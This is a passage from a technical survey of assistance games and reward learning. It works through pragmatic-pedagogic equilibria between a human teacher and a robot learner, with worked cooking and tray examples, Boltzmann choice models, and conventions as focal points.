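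Suppose the robot starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to consider lava harmless or terrible. No path in her test environment touches lava, so she would be equally likely to write the same reward function in either case, and the robot's belief stays at one half. Reading the human as a teacher made the robot more certain in the pavement example, but here it leaves the robot less certain than a literal reading would. The human on the pavement could have walked on the grass and chose not to, whereas Alice never had to consider lava, so its absence from her function is no evidence of what she thinks of it.

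A robot that is uncertain about the reward may still cross lava. If it assigned a probability of only 0.1 to a 10-point penalty for lava, and crossing saved 2 points, crossing would gain 1 point on average, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions. On simulated maps with 5% lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward function literally. This held even when its sensors had no category for lava, though the task became much harder when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target.

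Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. They also tested the method without human designers, drawing the written reward functions at random or fixing them in advance, so the experiments do not show whether people write reward functions the way the model assumes.

A designer can fill in what one environment leaves out about the goal by considering another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which she writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, rather than one that works in all of them. The method treats each function as an observation about the same underlying goal. The paper reports less effort for designers and better results.

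*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that more feedback from a single environment cannot always fill such a gap. In the paper's model, each piece of feedback rules out some reward weights by showing that one path is better than another. If a second environment allows differences between paths that the first cannot produce, some wrong set of weights is consistent with every possible piece of feedback from the first. For example, Alice could not teach her robot about lava in a place without any, however many demonstrations she gave.

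The simulated teacher knows the true reward and picks the environments that together rule out the most possible rewards, then the most informative feedback within them. The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two paths, a correction, or an emergency stop. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one implies that many other actions would have been worse. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, since they can rank any two paths. In tests on two kinds of grid, each with 50 layouts, the learner lost little or no reward on the ten layouts it had never seen. It clearly lost reward when the same amount of feedback was chosen at random.

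The learner in these tests is literal. It uses ordinary IRL and does not account for the teacher's choice of environments. A pragmatic learner could also draw conclusions from the environments the teacher left out, but Larian and colleagues do not test this.

### When the assistant does the teaching

*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles in the assistance game. The user's goal is common knowledge, but only the assistant, a designer, knows how an object works. In the paper's game, the user wants to reach fruit behind locked doors. The designer places identical-looking keys on trays around the room, and the user has to work out which key opens which door.

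A literal designer puts each key where the user has to walk least, and a literal user assumes that a key opens a door close to it. A pragmatic designer gives up some convenience to make it clearer which door each key opens, and a pragmatic user interprets the placement with that in mind. In one room, a key lies on a tray halfway between two doors. A literal user thinks the key is equally likely to open either door. People favoured door 2, because a helpful designer with a key to door 1 would have used one of the trays on the left.

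Sixty people designed rooms, and another 50 judged the most common designs. The pragmatic model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the designers' choices, compared with 0.32 for the literal model. For the users' judgments, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.91, with overlapping confidence intervals. Ying and colleagues tuned every model to the data, and the pragmatic designer had an additional trade-off to tune, which may explain a little of its lead. As with the coloured tiles, the evidence that people shape their actions to inform someone is stronger than the evidence that the other person reads them that way. In most of these rooms, a user who assumed that keys lie near their doors would have predicted other users' judgments almost as well.

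## The equilibrium between a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot

A pragmatic robot has to predict how the human teaches, and a pedagogic human has to predict what the robot will infer. Fisac and colleagues looked for a pair of policies that makes both predictions correct, which they call the *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*. They express the human's choice, the robot's inference and the robot's choice in terms of a single function, $Q$.

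### Four linked equations

$Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the total reward the human and robot can expect if the world is in state $s$, the robot's belief is $b$, the human's goal is $\theta$, they now take actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and both follow the equilibrium afterwards. In ordinary IRL, the value of an action depends only on the state and the goal. Here it also depends on $b$, because a robot with a different belief will help differently later. $Q$ includes only task reward, with no bonus for a well-informed robot.

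The human sees the robot's action and then chooses her own by the Boltzmann rule:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big).$$

The human is pedagogic only because she favours actions that leave the team better off, and an action can do this by giving the robot useful information.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with her choice rule as the likelihood:

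$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

A literal robot uses the same formula, but with the choice rule of someone who ignores what it will infer.

The robot doesn't know $\theta$, so it chooses the action with the highest expected $Q$:

$$\pi^R(s, b) = \arg\max_{a^R} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

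The inner sum covers the ways she might respond to $a^R$. Since $Q$ includes the rewards from later turns, the robot may choose an action partly because her response to it will be informative. Fisac and colleagues model the robot as perfectly rational, so only the human's choices are noisy.

The last equation is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting now in terms of the value of the next turn:

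$$Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q'\big(s', b', \tilde a^H, \pi^R(s', b'); \theta\big)\big] + R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

$Q'$ is the value function for the next turn. The average is over the possible next states $s'$ and the human's next action $\tilde a^H$, which she again chooses by the Boltzmann rule. Her present action affects the future through the new state $s'$ and the robot's new belief $b'$.

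### One fixed point per step

The equations are circular. The human chooses by $Q$, which depends on the belief $b'$ that her action will produce. That belief depends on how likely the robot thinks she was to take the action under each goal, and so on her choice rule. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, the robot's new belief therefore depends on her whole policy as well as on the action it saw. If she would have picked tomatoes for soup, the robot learns something different from seeing her pick bread than it would if she picked at random.

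In an ordinary POMDP, the designer knows how to interpret each observation before planning starts. Here, that interpretation depends on the values that planning is supposed to find. Unless this circularity is resolved, it leads to an endless regress in which the human thinks about what the robot believes, the robot thinks about what the human thinks it believes, and so on.

Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last turn. That turn has no future rewards, so $Q$ is just the immediate reward. The human therefore has no reason to teach, and her choice doesn't depend on how the robot would interpret it. This is enough to compute the robot's best last action and the resulting reward for every possible belief.

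One turn earlier, those later values are known, and the only unknown is a table with the probability of each of her actions under each goal. The table determines the robot's belief after each action, those beliefs determine the values, and the Boltzmann rule turns the values into a new table. The solver looks for a fixed point, which is a table that reproduces itself. After finding one for every state, belief and robot action at this turn, it can treat the turn as known and move back another. The regress remains within each turn, but only as the condition that this small table reproduce itself.

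Economists and control theorists face the same circular problem in games with private information. In *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) broke it up in a similar way for players with separate, selfish aims. In their approach, when a player considers a different action, the others' rule for interpreting actions must stay fixed. The robot sees that the human picked up bread, but not that she has privately changed her policy, so she has to expect it to interpret bread as usual. Her equilibrium policy therefore appears twice in the equation, as the policy she chooses and as the rule the robot uses to interpret her actions.

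The Boltzmann rule removes one difficulty that Vasal and colleagues faced. If perfectly rational players never take some action, Bayes' rule is undefined when somebody takes it, and different conventions for what to believe then lead to different equilibria. A Boltzmann human takes every action with some probability, so the robot can always use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

Vasal and colleagues left open whether each step always has a solution. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2015) proved that a similar kind of equilibrium exists in a restricted class of games and conjectured that it exists in general. *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (2020) concludes that Vasal and colleagues' equations have a solution at every step. Both results are for fully rational players, so they do not establish whether a solution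 always exists with a Boltzmann human.

Large games are still hard to solve by working backwards, because the solver needs an answer for every belief the robot might hold. Fisac and colleagues approximated these beliefs with a finite set, and they acknowledge that the problem remains intractable in general.

### A tray on a counter

We can work through the circular dependence between the human and the robot by hand in a small game. The human wants either soup or a sandwich, with equal probability, and picks up either bread or tomatoes. She receives a reward of 1 if the ingredient belongs in her dish and 0 otherwise. The robot then places a tray of tools on a counter one metre long. The correct place for the tray is the stove end for soup and the other end for a sandwich. The reward for placing it is 1 minus the square of its distance, in metres, from the correct end. We set $\beta = 2$ and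 ignore discounting.

The robot does best by placing the tray at a distance from the sandwich end, in metres, equal to the probability it assigns to soup. If that probability is 0.8, the tray goes 80 centimetres along the counter. Every change in belief therefore changes the reward a little.

The calculation starts with a literal human, who picks tomatoes half the time and bread half the time when she wants soup, because both belong in it. When she wants a sandwich, she picks tomatoes with probability $1/(1+e^2) \approx 0.12$. A robot that expects this assigns soup a probability of 0.81 after she picks tomatoes and 0.36 after she picks bread.

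Suppose she anticipates where the tray will go. If she wants soup, picking bread would leave the tray 0.64 metres from the stove, for a loss of 0.41, while picking tomatoes would leave it 0.19 metres away, for a loss of 0.04. Tomatoes are worth 0.37 more, so she picks them with probability $1/(1+e^{-2 \times 0.37}) \approx 0.68$. When the robot takes this into account, its beliefs become more definite, which gives her more reason to pick tomatoes.

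| Round | Chance of tomatoes for soup | Chance of tomatoes for a sandwich | Belief in soup after tomatoes | Belief in soup after bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Fixed point | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

In the last row, her choices are the Boltzmann response to where the robot will put the tray, and the robot's beliefs follow from those choices by Bayes' rule.

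A fixed point must exist in a game with a single signal and a single response, by the argument that Zaslavsky and colleagues used for speakers and listeners. No step by either player can lower the entropy of the human's choices plus $\beta$ times the expected reward. At the pair of policies where this sum is largest, neither player's step can change the sum, so that pair is a fixed point. The argument does not carry over directly to longer games, in which the human's later choices are also noisy and depend on what the robot believes. It also does not rule out several fixed points, and Fisac and colleagues say there may be more than one.

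### How it differs from optimal play

The team-optimal pair for this game always uses tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich, and the tray always goes to the right end. This pair earns 2, compared with about 1.90 at the fixed point. Part of the difference comes from the human's slips, and part from the robot's hedging against them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing the optimal pair of policies does not solve the game, because a real robot has to cope with uncertainty about what the other player will do. Fisac and colleagues respond by dropping the assumptions that the human is perfectly rational and that the two players can agree on a plan beforehand. But each player still has to expect the other to be at the same fixed point, so they need matching ideas of how the other reasons instead of an agreed plan.

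Malik and colleagues avoid this circularity. Their planner considers complete plans for the robot, each specifying a response to every human action. A given plan determines the value of each of the human's actions, and therefore how she chooses. The planner then picks the plan with the highest expected reward. The method works for any human whose choices depend on these values, for example one who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. Malik and colleagues also point out that their exact method guarantees an optimal plan, while Fisac and colleagues' approximation over beliefs does not.

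This planner finds the team-optimal pair when the human is perfectly rational, but with a noisy human its result can differ from the equilibrium, because it accounts for how she will adapt to whatever plan it picks. In the tray game, it would choose a robot that acts as if it were certain, going all the way to the stove after tomatoes and all the way to the other end after bread. The human then has more to lose from an unclear signal, so she chooses more carefully, and the expected total rises to 1.92.

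The decisive plan works only if she can count on the robot to stick to it. Once she has adapted, the robot could do slightly better by hedging again. If the two kept adjusting to each other, they would return to the fixed point and its 1.90. So the equilibrium is not always the best a robot can do with a noisy human, even when the model of her is exactly right.

### How it differs from cooperative inference

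The teacher in cooperative inference also follows a Boltzmann rule, but her payoff is the logarithm of the learner's belief in the truth, which falls without limit as that belief approaches zero. When the only ingredients were bread and tomatoes, and the teacher had no chance of choosing tomatoes for a sandwich, mutual reasoning therefore led to a perfect code even at $\alpha = 1$.

In the tray game, a misunderstanding loses at most 1 point. So even if picking bread were certain to send the tray to the wrong end, a human with $\beta = 2$ who wants soup would pick tomatoes only 88% of the time. In general, when rewards are limited and $\beta$ is finite, every action keeps some minimum probability, so the code stays imperfect.

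How much she teaches also depends on the stakes. If the tray's position mattered three times as much, the chance of tomatoes for soup at the fixed point would rise from 0.80 to more than 0.99. If it mattered a tenth as much, the chance would be 0.52, hardly different from a literal human's. Cooperative inference has no measure of the stakes because the learner's belief is itself the goal. This is a natural assumption for lessons, which Shafto and colleagues were modelling.

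### How it differs from a literal robot that plans well

A robot can plan perfectly and still misunderstand the human if it uses the wrong probabilities for what she would do under each goal. This can happen even if the robot considers every future turn and acts to provoke an informative response. In one of Fisac and colleagues' cooking scenarios, a literal robot with a full POMDP planner fails to work out the recipe.

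In the tray game, a literal human and a literal robot earn 1.73 on average. If the human anticipates the robot's responses while the robot stays literal, the average rises to 1.82. The further rise to 1.90 comes from the robot adopting the right likelihood and from the clearer teaching this encourages. Better planning could not make up for the wrong likelihood, because the literal robot was already placing the tray in the best position for its belief.

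"Literal" means different things in these comparisons. In Fisac and colleagues' scenario, the literal robot assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew her goal, and so leaves it to do its share of the work. In Malik and colleagues' version, the literal robot assumes that she plans to cook by herself. The size of the gap between literal and pragmatic robots may depend on which assumption the experimenter chose.

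### Can she track the robot's belief?

The human's choice depends on the robot's belief $b$, which she cannot see. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that both players know the prior and see every action, so in theory either can calculate this belief for a given human policy. Fisac and colleagues do not expect people to do this exactly. They assume that the human can infer the belief from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the noise in her choices.

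This defence comes from Shafto and colleagues, who had recommended soft choice as a strategy for a fallible teacher, not as a description of her mistakes. Random noise describes some of these mistakes poorly. Suppose the human wants soup and wrongly thinks the robot already knows. She sees no reason to prefer tomatoes, so she picks bread half the time, and when she does, the robot's belief in soup drops to 0.17. In a longer game, she might make the same mistake on every turn. The robot's update treats mistakes on different turns as independent, so it would count each effect of the same misunderstanding as new evidence.

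People make lasting mistakes about what robots have learned. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analysed 816 statements by people who had watched robots learn by trial and error. Observers often mistook exploration for a failure to learn, and they missed gradual improvements. The paper concludes that people tend to equate visible success with learning, though these robots often learned most when they appeared to be failing. A robot in an assistance game learns from the human's actions rather than by trial and error, but its belief can also change without any visible change in what it does.

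Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measured how much a teacher's knowledge of the learner matters. The teacher shows a robot pairs of options and says which is better. In simulation, a robot whose teacher knew exactly what it believed needed about half as many rounds as a robot that chose its own questions. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, much of what they knew about the robot went out of date, and they lost part of this advantage.

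Mirenzi and Admoni therefore had the robot tell the teacher what it had learned, choosing the statement that would best correct her estimate of its belief. In a study with 101 people, each taking turns with a simulated second teacher, these corrective statements brought the robot's final belief closer to the true reward than either no statements or statements that summarised its average belief. But they improved how much the participants' own lessons helped only in comparison with no statements, not in comparison with the summaries. A robot can thus partly create the conditions that the equilibrium assumes, using messages that the four equations do not include.

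A teacher can also be wrong about how the robot interprets her. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) describes a robot that considers whether its teacher thinks it learns irrationally, and chooses feedback to correct that belief. In a card-sorting task, the robot begins its statements with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on its confidence. Fisac and colleagues assume that the human knows the rule the robot uses to interpret her, so she doesn't need this feedback.

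### Do both know $\beta$ and the prior?

To calculate the robot's belief, the human needs to know the prior its designer gave it and the value of $\beta$ it assumes for her, but ordinary users know neither. The robot has to know her real $\beta$, which also depends on the units of reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

Mutual reasoning can amplify a mistake about $\beta$. A pragmatic robot built for $\beta = 5$ would assign soup a probability of less than 0.01 after seeing the human pick up bread. But a human whose $\beta$ is 2, and who knows exactly how this robot will respond, would still pick bread 12% of the time when she wants soup. The correct probability of soup after she picks bread would be 0.11.

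### Are her mistakes Boltzmann mistakes?

Fisac and colleagues defend the Boltzmann rule as a well-established model of human choice in psychology and econometrics. One known weakness is that its predictions depend on how the designer counts the options. A second, identical loaf on the counter would give the human no new way to cook or to signal. But if the two loaves count as separate actions, the chance that she picks tomatoes when she wants soup falls from 0.80 to 0.57 at the new fixed point, and after she picks bread, the robot's belief that she wants soup rises from 0.17 to 0.30.

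The same problem affects quantal response equilibrium, a game theory concept in which all players choose noisily and expect the others to do the same. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) gives the example of two players who earn $1.80 if they coordinate on one outcome and $0.90 if they coordinate on another. Listing their safe alternative as two options instead of one makes the theory predict the worse outcome.

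Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by treating actions with equivalent effects as a single action. That works for identical loaves, but a designer may find it harder to decide whether two similar routes across a room count as one action. Malik and colleagues' method allows other kinds of noise, as long as her choices still depend on the values of her actions. Someone who picks up bread out of habit, whatever she is cooking, fits neither model.

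Fisac and colleagues also cite experiments by Shafto and colleagues as evidence that people are good at finding such equilibria. Those experiments involved no shared task, so they support the general pattern more than the particular equations. The robot needs people only to choose roughly as the equations predict, not to do the calculations.

### Is her goal on the list?

The robot's belief covers only the goals in $\Theta$. Suppose the human wants tomatoes on toast, but the designer listed only soup and sandwiches. When she picks up tomatoes, the pragmatic robot assigns soup a probability of 0.97, and nothing she does later can raise the probability of toast above zero. A literal robot would also be unable to assign toast a positive probability, but it would assign soup only 0.81.

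Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it saw an action that was improbable under every goal. Fisac and colleagues' equations have no such safeguard, since the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1. The safeguard would not help here anyway, because tomatoes are what the robot expects from someone who wants soup.

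## Signals that emerge in the cooking games

Fisac and colleagues computed their equilibrium for ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. The team earns a reward only if it makes the dish the human wants, and she can't or won't tell the robot which one that is.

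### A pause that means soup

In Fisac and colleagues' example, the human wants soup but the robot initially expects salad. Both dishes begin with chopped tomatoes and sliced bread. The two players can prepare these ingredients in a single turn, but doing so gives the robot no reason to stop expecting salad.

After that, the recipes diverge. Someone who wants salad has one job left, chopping the spinach, but someone who wants soup has nothing left to do, because only the robot can purée and toast. In the second turn, the robot can safely toast the bread while the human waits, since both dishes need it.

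When the human pauses, a pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, because a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal robot expects her to act as if the robot already knew the recipe. In that case, she might leave the spinach to the robot even if she wanted salad, so the pause is only weak evidence against salad.

Some made-up probabilities show how much this can matter. Suppose the robot initially gives salad a probability of 0.8, and that someone who wants soup always waits at this point. If the literal robot expects a salad-maker to wait half the time, its belief in soup after the pause is

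$$\frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.33,$$

so it carries on with the salad. If the pragmatic robot expects a salad-maker to wait only 5% of the time, its belief in soup rises to 0.83, and it purées the tomatoes. The choice is final, because neither player can take chopped spinach out again or turn a purée back into chopped tomatoes.

In Fisac and colleagues' solutions, the human takes the same actions with both robots, but only the pragmatic robot completes the soup. The difference in outcome in this scenario therefore comes entirely from how the robot interprets her actions.

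### Four recipes and a careless cook

Fisac and colleagues also solved games with four recipes, which the robot initially considers equally likely. The table gives the probability that the pair cooks the right dish in the equilibrium and under IRL, which pairs a literal human with a literal robot.

| Human | IRL | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 0.38 | 0.70 |
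| $\beta = 5$ | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Under IRL, a perfectly rational human ends up with the wrong dish 29% of the time, even though she makes no mistakes in her own part of the cooking. At the equilibrium, a fairly careless human with $\beta = 2.5$ does about as well as the perfectly rational human does under IRL, and a human with $\beta = 5$ does much better.

At $\beta = 1$ the equilibrium hardly helps. Both pairs succeed about a quarter of the time, as would a robot that picked one of the four recipes at random and cooked it correctly. The reward for the right dish is 1, so the value of an action is the probability of success after it. Suppose the human's best action leads to success 30% of the time and another action ruins the dish. At $\beta = 1$ she is only $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ times as likely to choose the best action as the one that ruins the dish.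 She therefore spoils many dishes herself, and her actions reveal little about the recipe however the robot interprets them.

If she is likely to make mistakes later, a good action now is worth less, so she is also less likely to choose it. At $\beta = 5$, she is likely to act well later, which makes her more likely to choose a good action now. If her best action leads to success 97% of the time, she is about 130 times as likely to choose it as one that ruins the dish.

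### Tomatoes for soup, nothing for a sandwich

In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, where the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, the robot starts with meat, which both dishes need. In the optimal solution, the human prepares tomatoes in the first turn if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. The robot can then infer from her first move which dish to make.

Two players can prepare four units in two turns. Soup takes all four, so neither player can be idle if the human wants soup. Starting with tomatoes both advances the soup and rules out a sandwich. A sandwich takes only three units, two of them bread, so one player has to be idle for one turn. The human idles in the first turn, when the robot can learn from it, and in the second turn each of them prepares a unit of bread.

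If the human were cooking alone, waiting would only delay the meal, since she would have to prepare all three units herself, one per turn. Malik and colleagues call the wait "pure signaling behavior". It means nearly the opposite of the pause in ChefWorld, where waiting indicated soup.

Malik and colleagues explain that the human would be more likely to confuse the robot if she prepared an ingredient for the sandwich instead. But bread would confuse only a robot that thought a soup-maker might also start with bread. Hadfield-Menell works through a version of the game in which the robot prepares bread first, and the human then adds bread for a sandwich or tomatoes for soup. This sequence also guarantees the right dish in two turns. A human who ignores the robot's need to learn might instead add meat, which both dishes still require. The robot would then have to guess what to do next and risk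 wasting food or time.

Malik and colleagues compared the optimal pair with IRL in games with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes. The optimal pair always made the right dish, while IRL failed up to half the time. Some of IRL's failures may come from duplicated work rather than from inference. The literal human plans to cook alone, so it may prepare meat in the first turn while the robot does the same, and neither dish uses two units of meat.

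### Why the planner finds these signals

Malik and colleagues did not include any reward for teaching. The signals follow from the way their planner works out the human's choice. Like other POMDP solvers, it works backwards from the last turn and stores a value $\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta)$ for every plan $\sigma$ the robot might follow, with a separate entry for each possible goal. The robot doesn't know the goal, so it has to average these entries using its belief. The human does know it, and as Hadfield-Menell proves, the entry for her true goal is exactly what the plan is worth to her. The planner can therefore compute her best action directly, using what Malik and colleagues call a *modified Bellman update*:

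$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = \max_{a^H} \Big\{ R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta) \Big\}.$$

Here $a^R$ is the robot's current action under the plan, and $v(a^H)$ is the plan it will follow after seeing the human take action $a^H$. Her action has a higher value if it leads the robot to continue with a more helpful plan, and the maximum takes this into account. For a human who makes mistakes, the planner replaces the maximum with an average over her likely choices.

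Suppose the robot plans to prepare meat first. It will then prepare tomatoes if the human has prepared tomatoes, and bread if she has done anything else. If she wants soup and starts with bread, the robot will add a second unit of bread and ruin the soup, so starting with bread is worth 0 to her. Starting with tomatoes is worth 1, ignoring discounting. If she wants a sandwich, tomatoes are worth 0, while bread and waiting are both worth 1. The planner only has to look up what the robot would do after each of her actions.

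The modified update also makes the games much easier to solve, because it involves only the robot's own actions at each step. The original conversion to a POMDP was impractical because it also involved an exponentially growing set of rules for the human.

With two ingredients and three recipes, Malik and colleagues' method took 0.11 seconds and the original took 395 seconds. With four or more recipes, the original method ran out of memory, but the new one solved a six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. Adding ingredients was harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the original did not finish within two hours, and the new one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues used approximate versions for games with up to seven ingredients.

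### Cooking with an imperfect human

The four-recipe comparison in ChefWorld changed the human and the robot together, so it cannot separate their contributions. Malik and colleagues varied them independently in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. They trained each robot on one model of the human, then paired it with humans who followed that model or a different one. "Noisy" humans in the table are Boltzmann-rational, and the others always take the action they consider best. Each entry is the share of games in which the pair made the right dish.

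| Actual human | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

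Averaged over the four robots, human-robot pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught, whether she was rational or noisy. When she did not teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was noisy.

Noise did much less damage when the human was pedagogic than when she was literal. This is probably because a Boltzmann-rational human is less likely to make a mistake the more harmful she thinks it is, and the pedagogic human counts confusing the robot as a harm. The literal human doesn't, so she has no reason to avoid an action that is misleading but otherwise harmless.

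In one cooking game, the human's behaviour mattered more than the robot's model of her. When the human was pedagogic, a robot that expected a rational literal human did as well as the two pragmatic robots. In ChefWorld, the robot's interpretation was decisive. The human can signal her goal more clearly in the first game, where tomatoes rule out a sandwich even for a literal robot. A human who wants soup in ChefWorld cannot purée the tomatoes herself, so she has no equally clear action to take.

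The exception was the robot that expected a noisy literal human, which succeeded only 75% of the time with pedagogic humans. It may have mistaken some of their deliberate signals for errors.

Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 kinds of human behaviour. In some, the human occasionally chose at random, and in others she received an extra reward of 0.25 every time she waited. The extra reward makes the test demanding, because a human who likes waiting may wait when a teacher would do so only as a signal. The pairs were again much more successful when the human taught, and her imperfections again did less harm.

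### What the simulations leave open

Apart from a small pilot study by Malik and colleagues, all these experiments used simulated players. The pedagogic humans chose their actions using values that accounted for the robot's plan, and the imperfect ones were noisy or biased versions of the same model. The robots started with a short, complete list of recipes. The results therefore show that useful signals can arise from a shared reward alone, but not that real people would choose the same signals.

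In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that researchers should approach equilibrium analysis of these games "carefully". He thinks it is mainly useful for finding the limits of communication. If even the best possible pair leaves the robot ignorant of part of the human's goal, the two need more interaction before anyone deploys the robot. He also warned that a code can convey a lot when both players use it, but that the robot can perform arbitrarily badly if they use different codes. In the sandwich game, a human who pauses because she is looking for the tomatoes would make the robot certain that she doesn't want soup.

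Laidlaw and colleagues have since built a Minecraft assistant that works at a far larger scale. In simulation, it built about a quarter of each house and could learn from corrections. After it made the walls too tall and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. However, their model of the human was fixed, so the simulated human could not adapt its signals to how the assistant would interpret them, as the human does at a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compute such an equilibrium using a short chain of reasoning that works for one class of problems.

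## Several equilibria and the choice of a convention

Fisac and colleagues use an example to show that a game can have more than one pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. A human wants a robot to bring her either a blue object or a red one, and she can only press a blue button or a red button. If she expects the robot to match the colours, she presses blue when she wants the blue object, and the robot does best to match them. If she expects it to swap the colours, she presses blue when she wants the red object, and the robot does best to swap them. In either case, neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

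Let the right object earn 1 and the wrong one 0, and let her be equally likely to want either. The two then earn, on average:

| | Robot matches the colours | Robot swaps the colours | Robot picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human presses the matching button | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Human presses the opposite button | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Human presses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Yang and colleagues obtain the same three values for a teacher with a fixed code and three different learners. The bottom right corner is also an equilibrium. If the robot ignores the buttons, the human gains nothing by preferring one, and if she presses at random, the robot gains nothing by responding to her presses. Two players who each choose a code by tossing a coin also average 1/2. A code is therefore useful only if something leads both players to the same one.

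### Conventions and focal points

The philosopher David Lewis analysed this kind of problem in *Convention* (1969). In a *signalling game*, a sender knows the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and then acts. Both want the act to suit the state. In Lewis's example, a sexton signals to Paul Revere by hanging one lantern in a church tower if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well, as long as Revere knew it. On Lewis's account, the lanterns get their meaning from a convention, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though a different one would have worked. The buttons get their meaning in the same way. Most actions in an assistance game also contribute directly to the task, as picking up tomatoes does to making soup.

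In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon stands out, and each person can expect the other to notice that, even though it is no better for a meeting than eleven. Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*.

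Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on matching colours for the same reason, and they suggest that robots will need to take this into account. But a robot can't infer this convention from the payoffs, because they stay the same when the buttons are renamed. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that focal points usually depend on labels that mean something to both players because of a shared background. A robot that knows only the rewards lacks that background.

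### How the literal human selects a code

Sometimes the task favours one code. If the players' reasoning starts from a literal human, an action that serves one goal slightly better than another can become the signal for that goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call the literal human an "implicit saliency model" and use her to break ties in a block-building game.

Suppose that a literal human presses the blue button 51% of the time when she wants the blue object and 49% of the time when she wants the red one, perhaps because her hand drifts towards the object she wants. After she presses blue, a literal robot's belief that she wants blue is only 0.51, but it has to bring one of the objects, so it brings the blue one. A pedagogic human anticipates this and, at $\beta = 2$, presses the matching button 88% of the time. A pragmatic robot that expects this then has a belief of 0.88 that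 she wants the object matching the button she pressed. If the two initial percentages were swapped, the same steps would lead to the opposite code, in which pressing blue signals that she wants red.

A small difference grows this quickly only because the robot has to commit to one object. In cooperative inference with $\alpha = 1$, the difference would not grow. The rows and columns of the starting table already sum to 1, so rescaling leaves the learner's belief at 0.51. With $\alpha = 2$, the log odds double in every round, and the belief passes 0.99 after seven rounds.

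Starting from the literal human can also steer the players away from a worse code. In the tray game, the human picks up bread or tomatoes, and the robot then places a tray at the end of the counter that suits soup or a sandwich. If the tray's position matters three times as much as originally, "bread for soup, tomatoes for a sandwich" is also an equilibrium. A human making a sandwich picks up a useless tomato because the robot would respond to bread by putting the tray at the wrong end. If they make no mistakes, the players earn 3.5 on average with this code and 4 with the natural one. Literal humans pick tomatoes more often for soup, so reasoning that starts from them leads to the better code.

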